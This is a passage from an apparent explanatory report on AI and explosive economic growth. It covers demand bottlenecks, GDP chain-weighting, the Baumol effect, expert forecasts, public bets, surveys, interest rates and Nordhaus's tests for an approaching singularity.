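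Erdil and Besiroglu think f is realistically 5–10% and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.7. Output could then rise by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 20,000 before human services held it back. With less favourable values, an f of 25% and a σ of one-third, the limit is only eightfold. They round this up to tenfold and say it would still mean explosive growth if reached in less than a decade. An eightfold rise would have to happen in less than eight years to average 30% growth a year. They think a preference for human services is very unlikely to block explosive growth, partly because AI systems that owned property might buy some of the output. They add that energy use or military power could still explode even if GWP didn't.

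Their formula assumes that the human fraction stays the same as people get richer, but Imas thinks it would grow. He calls the goods in this fraction relational, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he defines them as goods whose value comes partly from a human's involvement. According to research he cites by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift in spending between sectors, and changing prices explain about a quarter.

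Imas also has experimental evidence that people value exclusivity. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. In another, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if it was human-made but only 21% if it was AI-generated. These results support the idea that some of the value of handmade things comes from their scarcity, but they are little evidence of what share of their income people would spend on such things if they were much richer.

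In a comment on *What will be scarce?*, Philip Trammell, co-author of a review of AI growth models, objects that Imas leaves out new goods. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Live Nation's figures support him, since $25 billion is about 0.02% of world output. But Imas also includes education, care and hospitality. These and similar jobs employ nearly 50 million Americans, almost a third of all workers. Trammell and Imas disagree largely over how much of that work people would still want a person to do if a machine did it equally well.

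The share of spending matters because statisticians weight each sector's growth by it. If the supply of human services can't grow at all, total growth is the growth of machine-made output multiplied by its share of spending. Total growth therefore falls to a given rate when human services reach these shares:

| Growth of machine-made output | Total growth of 30% | Total growth of 10% | Total growth of 3% |
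|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 25% | 75% | 93% |
| 60% a year | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 100% a year | 70% | 90% | 97% |

If human services made up 25% of spending, growth might not be explosive, but their share would have to exceed 90% to bring growth down to today's rate. Reaching such shares could take a long time. If human services start at 10% of spending, machine-made output grows by 40% a year and σ is 0.7, their share reaches 25% after about eight years and 75% after 23. Workers moving into human services from other jobs would slow this rise. If σ is one-third instead, the share reaches 25% in less than two years.

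### Who would buy if wages collapsed?

People may want more goods but have no money to buy them. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, so total demand is only 200 units a day, even though the machines could produce 10,000.

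He also gives a numerical version, in which output depends on how much people spend:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − spending per extra dollar of income)

In a simple example, workers at first receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents. The average is 62 cents, so with baseline consumption of 38, output is 100. If wages then fall to 5% of income, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Even if cheaper goods raise baseline consumption to 40, output falls to about 52.

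This version has no investment, so whatever owners save disappears from the economy. When Imas adds investment, output stays at 100 only if more than half of it is invested. He considers that unrealistic, and output instead falls to about 37. But several fast-growth models require investing about half of output, and if capital is worth three years of output, as in his example, that would be enough for growth of about 12% a year. The same savings could therefore produce a slump or a boom, depending on whether firms expect new machines to be profitable.

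The assumption about investment also explains why economists can disagree so much about how the same fall in labour's share of income would affect output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, that share falls from 60% to 45%, and GDP ends up about a third higher than without AI because firms can sell everything they produce. In Imas's version without investment, the same fall would reduce output by about 18%.

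A single firm has little reason to prevent a slump. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers, and one of them replaces an employee who earns and spends $50,000. It saves the whole wage but loses only about $5,000 in sales, while its rivals lose the rest. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that firms in this position automate more than is good for them collectively, and that neither new competitors nor spending by owners fully solves the problem. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Falk and Tsoukalas, in which automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

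But one firm's lost revenue can be someone else's saving. The consultancy Capital Economics points out that if AI replaces travel agencies, their customers have more to spend on other things.

Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, though it could push growth toward the lower end of forecasts. Owners may find new things to buy, and governments can redistribute income. In his example without investment, output would stay at 100 if owners spent 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, or if governments moved about half of all income from owners to workers, which is a very large transfer. Imas prefers to give everyone a stake they couldn't sell in a national investment fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund.

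Relational goods would also help sustain demand, because owners who hire tutors and musicians pay wages that those people can spend. But this would slow growth, since it moves spending into work whose output depends on the number of people.

Falling wages could also cause too little saving. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the economy's machines. In one simulation, automation raises national income by 7.8% at first. Then wages and savings fall, the capital stock shrinks by 65%, and income ends up 4.2% below where it began. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

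### A shrinking market for innovators

In the layoff models, firms automate too much. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how firms might instead automate too little. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* explains the mechanism using what appears to be an earlier version of the model.

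As AI takes over more tasks, income moves from workers to owners, who invest much of it in more AI, so consumption becomes a smaller share of output. A firm that pays to automate another task has to recover the cost from later profits, which depend on consumers. If it expects the consumer market to shrink, it doesn't invest, and automation stalls even though the technology would work.

The model has two kinds of households, workers and owners, who spend different shares of their income. New firms enter whenever they expect to profit from an innovation. BIS sets profit margins, product turnover and the lifespan of innovators' profits at standard estimates, then varies how much AI can automate and how much innovation depends on consumers:

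| Scenario | Growth | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity gain | Rises by a constant margin | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps rising | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

The natural interest rate is the rate that keeps spending in line with what the economy can produce. In the BIS model, labour's share of income falls towards zero with transformative AI, and falls less in the bottleneck case. BIS's chart of these paths runs to 2060 and its growth axis stops at 5%, so the model is more useful for judging whether an AI boom could sustain itself than whether growth could reach 30%.

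The result depends on innovators needing consumers, but a company that designs a better mining robot sells it to mines, and its market grows when the economy invests more. BIS acknowledges that the outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer demand and how quickly competition erodes those profits. Competition may already be a problem. According to an Epoch AI discussion of growth models, language model developers keep paying for better models, but rivals then overtake them and take their customers.

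Consumption can also grow while its share of output shrinks. Suppose that share falls from 80% to 20% over ten years. If output grows by 10% a year, consumers buy 35% less at the end than at the start. If it grows by 30%, they buy 3.4 times as much. The break-even growth rate is about 15% a year, so a demand bottleneck is more likely to stop a moderate acceleration than one that is already explosive. Consumption might not fall that far, since Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation of AI workers' costs required saving only 20–40% of output.

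### How long can investment grow without consumers?

Factories could keep building more factories for years without selling anything to consumers. China has come closest to this. In the late 2000s it invested over 40% of its GDP while households consumed less than 40%, and it grew by around 10% a year. However, it could also sell to consumers abroad, which the world as a whole can't do.

Owners might accept a long wait if their investments returned 30% a year, and governments competing for military power might not need consumers. But private investors must believe that someone will eventually buy what the machines make, and that belief can change suddenly. BIS notes that the canal, railway and dotcom booms all attracted more capital than their commercial returns could justify, and that recessions followed. Such a reversal would do more damage if investment made up a larger share of the economy.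 If investment were 80% of output and halved in a year, output would fall by 40% unless consumers or governments bought more.

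## Would GDP statistics show the acceleration?

Machines could produce vastly more of nearly everything without official growth figures rising much. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, and people often spend a smaller share of their income on things that become abundant. If they shift their spending to new products whose output grows slowly, measured growth can stay low while living standards rise very fast.

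### How chain-weighting works

Real GDP growth is supposed to measure the rise in quantities and leave out the rise in prices. In its simplest form,

growth of real GDP = sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a product accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to GDP. Statisticians update the shares every period and multiply the resulting growth rates together, a method called chain-weighting.

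Until 1996, US statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows why they stopped. The products that get cheaper tend to be the ones whose output grows fastest, so old prices give them too much weight. US growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices, and the last figure is above the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

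The formula now in use, named after the economist Irving Fisher, is

1 + growth = √(L × P)

L compares the output of two periods at the earlier period's prices, and P compares it at the later period's prices. Suppose people spend $10 on computing and $90 on everything else. Each year the output of computing doubles and its price falls by 60%, while everything else stays the same:

| | First year | Tenth year | All ten years |
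|---|---|---|---|
| Output of computing | Doubles | Doubles | 1,024-fold |
| Computing's share of spending at the start | 10% | 1.5% | 10% |
| GDP growth, chain-weighted | 7.1% | 1.0% | 38% |
| GDP growth at the original prices | 10% | 98% | 103-fold |

The chain-weighted figure is more sensible, because people who spend less on computing as it gets cheaper value the thousandth unit much less than the first. Hardly anyone would have bought a thousand units at the original price.

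### Food and string quartets

Chain-weighting can still give strange results when people's tastes change as they get richer. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. Each good can add only so much to a person's well-being, however much of it she has.

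To put numbers on this, apply the earlier satiation formula, B − 1/c, to each good, where c is its quantity. An extra unit is then worth 1/c², so total spending on the good is proportional to 1/c. Because food grows faster than music, spending on quartets rises by about 4% a year relative to spending on food:

| Years after quartets reach 10% of spending | Quartets' share | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
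| 0 | 10% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 44% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 84% | 1.6% |
| 150 | 97% | 1.1% |

After a century, real GDP is about 23 times its initial level. If nobody had invented quartets, it would be 132 times its initial level, even though people would have the same amount of food and no music. If all the quartets stopped playing at the end of the century, GDP would fall, leaving it far below that of an economy that had the same food but had never had music.

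None of this happens if everyone has the same tastes and the share of spending that goes to each product depends on prices but not on income. Economists call such preferences homothetic. They can be represented by a number U that is higher for combinations of products people prefer and doubles when the quantity of every product doubles. A product's share of spending equals the percentage by which U rises when people get 1% more of it. Real GDP growth is the sum of each product's growth rate times its share of spending, so it equals the growth of U. Real GDP therefore rises whenever people get a combination they prefer, and the order of events doesn't affect it.

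Real preferences aren't like this. Hungry people can do without music, while well-fed people will pay a lot for it.

Better data wouldn't solve the problem, because the statisticians in the example already know every price and quantity. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) uses choice experiments to estimate what products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras are worth to people. This fills a gap in GDP, which largely leaves out free products. But when tastes vary with income, there is no single U for the improved figures to measure.

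In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell argues that two economies could start and end identical yet have very different measured growth in between, because they invented things in a different order. Doubling the number of concerts raises GDP by about 7% if concerts make up 10% of spending, but by 41% if they make up 50%.

The Cato Institute defends GDP as one of economists' most reliable indicators of well-being. Trammell agrees that people usually live better in countries and decades with higher GDP, but he argues that this pattern doesn't show which of two possible futures is better. In a world that keeps inventing slow-growing products, each new product can make people better off while lowering GDP growth, even as richer countries remain better places to live than poorer ones.

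### Could growth stay low after full automation?

The Baumol effect usually slows growth because people still have to do some of the work. In Trammell's version, machines can do all the work, and the slow-growing products are new ones. He describes a typical cycle in which a product starts with a tiny share of spending because it is expensive, gains share as its price falls, and loses share once people have plenty. GDP growth therefore mostly reflects products in the middle of this cycle.

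Trammell takes this to an extreme in a model where every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are. By then, people have moved their spending to things that are still scarce. The output of each product goes to infinity, but the GDP growth rate never changes. Horii (2023) likewise explains stable GDP growth by the introduction of a constant number of new goods each year in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*.

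However, the growth rate in Trammell's model depends on how quickly products go through this cycle. If they take a century to go from first sale to free, GDP grows by about 4% a year. If AI shortened that to a decade, GDP would grow by 49% a year. For GDP growth to stay low, AI would have to change which products people buy without making those products mature much faster.

Trammell gives two reasons why new products might grow slowly. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers learn more slowly while they are still making small quantities. But AI could supply many more researchers, so neither reason is conclusive.

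Trammell concludes that prosperity could explode without GDP exploding, and vice versa. If slow-growing human services or beach rentals held GDP back, a government could make GDP growth explode by banning them, but people would be worse off. He had earlier written that he didn't consider the argument a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth after full automation. In the interview, he said growth might stay near today's rate for a while, but it would be "pretty weird" if it stayed there indefinitely.

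His own estimates are extremely wide. He gives even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate, including a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will hold it there permanently. If everything is automated, his central guess is that growth will peak at millions of times today's rate. He bases this guess on octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

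### AI output that GDP barely registers

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate what AI already produces in the United States by treating it as a separate country that buys electricity and labour from people and sells them services. This country's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, up 145% in a year and similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, AI output grew by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025, and AI GDP by about 2,600%.

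Most of that growth comes from the quality adjustment:

| | Growth before the adjustment | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI models | Spending rises 2.4-fold | Price of a given performance falls 94% | 39-fold |
| Training AI models | Computing rises 3.1-fold | Better methods, about threefold | 9-fold |

For the first row, Korinek and McKelvey track the price of the cheapest model at each level of test performance. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by 97% a year, but answers got about 2.2 times as long, so the price per answer fell by 94%. They have little data on how AI companies divide their computing power, so they assume half goes to training. They also assume the companies' profit margins stayed about the same.

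The adjustment treats test performance as economic value. When a model with the same score costs a sixteenth as much, the adjustment counts each dollar as buying sixteen times the output. But a law firm that needs one summary of a contract gains little from being able to afford sixteen. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this gap. Because of it, their estimate is better evidence of how fast AI's capacity is growing than of how much people benefit from it.

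A commenter on the newsletter Import AI asked what value AI adds that isn't already in consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. GDP includes a law firm's fees, which partly cover the cost of the AI it uses, but the statistics could miss an improvement in its legal advice. If all the quality gains in AI passed directly into final products, US growth would have been higher than reported, by about 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and don't claim that the error is large enough today to change the headline figures much.

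They think this could change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare its price with wages rather than with the price of last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so quickly. AI's share of spending would rise, and growth that had been almost invisible could appear in GDP suddenly.

### What else could people measure?

Other yardsticks avoid some of these problems but have their own:

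| Yardstick | What it would miss | What it could count by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Better software, medicine and efficiency | Waste |
| Industrial capacity | Services and new kinds of products | Factories that benefit nobody |
| Living standards | Weapons and other output people don't enjoy | Changes in how much people fear death |

Energy use can also settle Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders in *Explosive Growth Bet*, and it doesn't depend on prices or tastes. But AI can produce more without using more energy. The UK government reports that the energy used per ChatGPT prompt has fallen tenfold since 2023, so people could send ten times as many prompts with the same electricity. Primary energy also includes the heat that coal plants waste, so replacing them with solar panels can lower the total without reducing the electricity supply.

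**Industrial capacity.** Counts of robots, power plants and factories would show a self-reproducing industry directly. Trammell suggests an earlier sign, which he calls the network-adjusted capital share. When someone pays $5 for a coffee, some of the money goes to the café's staff, some to its owners and some to suppliers, who pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. The measure is the share of the $5 that goes to owners anywhere in this chain. If owners received all of it, production could continue without workers.

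The share for US semiconductors has stayed at about half, though the detailed figures come out only every five years. The measure also doesn't capture how fast an industry grows. A fully automated factory that took fifty years to copy itself would score the same as one that took a month.

**Living standards.** Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer well-being from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It depends both on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much they value an extra dollar, which interest rates help to estimate:

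growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, this gives 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year. At that rate, well-being has risen about sevenfold, whereas conventional calculations based on consumption show it roughly doubling. The method would count new medicines and string quartets without requiring an estimate of how fast their output grows.

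However, this measure is too sensitive to be suitable for detecting an acceleration quickly. In the same calculation by Trammell and Jones, well-being falls by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. If the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the US Treasury bill rate, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940.

The August 2026 bet on US growth depends entirely on the official chain-weighted series. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a more flexible bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if GWP in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan himself judges the outcome, and has agreed to count output that statisticians might leave out, such as things autonomous AIs build in space. He would still have to decide how to weight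 different kinds of output, such as food and string quartets.

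## Why do forecasts differ so much, and what do the data show so far?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to 30% a year or more. They differ partly because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, but experts also disagree about growth when they assume the same AI capabilities. In the latest US data, growth and productivity are close to their usual rates, while investment in computing has risen sharply.

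### The range of forecasts

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected estimates published since 2023, including these:

| Forecaster | Date | AI's effect on yearly growth | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | April 2024 | +0.07 points | US productivity over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | +0.15 points | US output to 2035 |
| IMF | April 2025 | +0.2 points | Europe over five years |
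| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | June 2024 | +0.7 to 1.3 points | Productivity over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | +1.5 points | US labour productivity, for ten years after wide adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Growth of 18% | Full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | March 2025 | Growth of 30% | World output by 2035 |

The two highest figures come from models, and the people who build a model don't always believe its output. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he didn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

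Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20% of US tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation saves 27% of the labour cost of each, and labour is a little over half of total cost, so he estimates that productivity will rise by about 0.7% over the decade. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is about 0.7% every year, ten times as much. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both estimates use the same formula and differ only in their inputs.

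The gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts is much larger. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces it to disagreements over which work AI can do, how much friction slows its use, and whether it can automate innovation.

People at AI companies mostly give higher numbers. In February 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentioned growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. In August 2026, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. His critics took this to mean growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would require only about 15% a year.

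Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's leaders, suggested that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Reaching that level from about $32 trillion in 2026 would take growth of roughly 8% a year, including inflation, which is still below 10%.

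### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The September 2026 essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* by Moll and Imas is the most direct answer to these predictions. They are very optimistic about AI itself and think its capabilities are already exploding. They also accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, or even an economy that doubles every year. An undergraduate textbook model produces such growth once machines can replace labour.

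They argue that annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely over the next 10–15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will become. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold in 15 years takes 16.6% a year, and at that rate the economy would be a hundred times as large after 30 years.

For double-digit growth, they say, five conditions must all hold. Each has a possible reply:

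| Condition | Reply |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | AI can do some of its own integration, and new firms can bypass slow ones |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines make, so messy jobs, relational goods and scarce materials don't hold growth back | Companies would aim their research at whatever is scarce |
| Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it | Owners and governments can spend or invest what workers no longer earn |
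| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value | Steady losses lower output more than they lower its growth |
| AI automates research, and technology improves explosively | Robots that build robots could produce fast growth with little new technology |

A list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five independently had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 8%. But they aren't independent, because an AI that could automate research would also be good at designing robots for messy jobs and at defending networks. The fifth condition also isn't strictly necessary, since in Binder's estimates a fully automated economy could double every year or two mainly by building more of the same machines.

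The cyberattack condition also seems too strict. If attacks cost nothing one year and 5% of output the next, growth in the second year would fall from 15% to about 9%. If they cost 5% again in the third year, growth would return to 15%. Attacks would do lasting damage to growth only if the losses kept rising, or if the attacks destroyed machines and scared off investors.

Thinking in levels also has a weakness, because people judge how rich they could become by what they have seen. An economy that grows by 10% a year more than quadruples in 15 years. China managed this, though it was catching up with richer countries.

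The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions, which are hard to meet in so short a time. Binder estimates that growth would average about 17% a year in the first few years after full automation. For growth to reach double digits that way by 2041, robots would have to be able to do nearly all physical work by the late 2030s. That is possible, but it leaves little time for slow adoption or for building power lines and new mines. Moll and Imas therefore have a stronger case about the date than about whether such growth will ever happen.

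### What the bet reveals

Moll has also put money on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, three people staked $60,000 on US output per person rising by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and two people staked $240,000 against it:

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
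| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The parties will adjust the payments for inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that MacAskill chooses. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet depends on the parties' reputations.

At odds of four to one, both sides expect to break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but the odds don't show by how much. Moll would expect to make about $9,000 if he put the chance at 2%, and a small profit even if he put it at 18%. The 20% figure is also not a market price, since only five people took part and one of them supplied five-sixths of the money on his side.

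Money may also be worth less to the winners after a boom. If everyone were so much richer that an extra dollar mattered half as much, the break-even chance would rise from one in five to one in three. Adjusting for inflation doesn't remove this problem.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine. The bet is good evidence that the two sides really disagree, but it is evidence of little else.

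### Capabilities, economics or starting beliefs?

Economists and AI companies agree that AI could have a large effect on the economy, but they disagree about how large and how soon. In July 2026, more than 200 researchers and executives signed a statement that AI could transform the economy significantly and rapidly (Hemmadi, 2026, *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*).

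Cunningham's explanation is that forecasters mostly share the same economics but expect different AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked people what they expected for US growth, and then what they would expect if AI progress were "rapid". In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth:

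| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the scenario of rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. But most of the disagreement among experts remained when they assumed the same AI progress, so Karger and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree mainly about economics.

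The two explanations may apply to different people. Acemoglu's published forecast assumes that AI will affect under 5% of tasks within a decade, while Korinek's highest figures assume that it can do all of them, so their forecasts differ largely because of their assumptions about AI and how quickly firms adopt it. The survey respondents all answered the same question, and few expected anything like the growth that company leaders describe. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so we can learn little from the results about disagreements over explosive growth.

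The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth is surprisingly low for a world with such capable AI. Suppose "most tasks" means 60% and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. The formulas for partial automation then imply that unlimited output of those tasks would multiply total output by about 1.5 if workers couldn't move to other tasks, and by 3.7 if they could. Over twenty years, that would add 2 to 7 percentage points to annual growth. The economists expect only one extra point, so they must be assuming that much of the technology goes unused for decades, or that other things go wrong.

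The economists' written reasons fit this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists slow and uneven adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) likewise predicts that large changes will take a few decades. Moll and Imas are more optimistic, with a baseline of 4–5% growth that is higher than the median economist expects even if AI progress is rapid.

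Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) offers a third explanation. Its author, who took the sceptical side in the magazine's 2023 debate, thinks the arguments are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience almost unrelated to AI. Economic models don't settle the matter because the same model can produce explosive growth or business as usual, depending on its assumptions.

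The best evidence for this comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The organisers shared each side's arguments and rewarded people for predicting the other side's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20–80 hours each on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

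By Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in any other would raise a forecaster's probability of explosive growth from 2.5% to about 5%, or from 25% to 40%. Raising it from 2.5% to 25% would require evidence that is 13 times as likely. No growth model is evidence that strong, but a few years of rapidly rising productivity might be.

### Does the record on AI carry over to GDP?

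Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

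This is a good reason to give AI experts more weight on what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust them on GDP. Even the economic forecast Todd checked was about AI companies. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count they had reached $100 billion, about 0.3% of US GDP, by July.

The survey by Karger and colleagues also found that economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3% if they became certain of rapid AI progress. Forecasts of ordinary growth have been about right so far, but most people who expect explosive growth didn't expect it by 2026 either.

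### What interest rates imply

Bond prices are another source of forecasts, from people with much more money at stake. If people expect to be far richer in the future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. Rearranging the earlier formula for saving gives

r = ρ + η × g

where r is now the interest rate after inflation, g is expected growth, and ρ (impatience) and η are as before. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and η at 1. If investors were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate would rise from 3% to 31%.

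Real interest rates are far below what we would expect if markets anticipated explosive growth. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and around 2.5% in 2025. Chow and colleagues modeled what the 30-year rate would be under influential AI forecasts from the time and a 15% chance that advanced AI would end the world. They got 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without advanced AI, and concluded that markets didn't expect either explosive growth or extinction with high probability.

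The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds evidence that higher expected growth raises real interest rates. It recommends using interest rates rather than share prices to gauge market expectations, because AI could move share prices either way. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

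Interest rates are a poor guide to small probabilities, though. Suppose growth is certain to be 2% for twenty years, after which there is some chance that it jumps to 30%. With Chow and colleagues' values, the 30-year rate would rise by this much:

| Chance of explosive growth in twenty years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 100% | 8.1 points |

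A 20% chance of a boom has so little effect on interest rates because most of a bond's value comes from scenarios in which its owner would still need the money. Even if the boom made everyone infinitely rich, a 20% chance of it would raise rates by at most about 0.75 percentage points.

Interest rates rose by almost one percentage point between the end of 2022 and 2025, about what a one-in-four chance of explosive growth would produce. But central banks, government borrowing and the cost of building data centres also affect rates, so we can't attribute the whole rise to expectations about AI. The rates are compatible with a substantial minority chance of explosive growth within thirty years, but hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that it is more likely than not.

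### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus checked economic data for signs that explosive growth was approaching. If computers were replacing labour easily enough to cause it, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should climb towards 100%, and computing should become a larger part of all capital. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but slowly enough to put a singularity roughly a century or more away.

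The latest US figures give a similar picture, with one exception:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Latest figures | Earlier figures | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in output per person | 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.96% a year since 1947 | No |
| Faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP) | 0.97% a year, five-year average to 2025 | 1.2% a year, 1950–2023 | No |
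| Rising capital share of income | 42% in 2023 | About 35% on average since 1950 | Slowly |
| More investment in computing | 1.4% of GDP in early 2026 | 0.7% before the AI boom | Yes |

The two TFP figures come from different series, so the apparent slowdown may not be real, but there is no sign of acceleration. For comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to yearly TFP growth. Even if capital's share had risen from 35% to 42% in only twenty years, reaching 100% at that pace would take more than 160 more years.

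A slow rise in capital's share doesn't rule out rapid automation, because in Aghion and colleagues' model the share levels off even as machines take over nearly every task. Chow and colleagues point out that Nordhaus's tests also depend on particular assumptions about how computers replace labour.

Productivity is therefore the most useful figure in the table. Unlike GDP, TFP doesn't rise simply because companies are building data centres.
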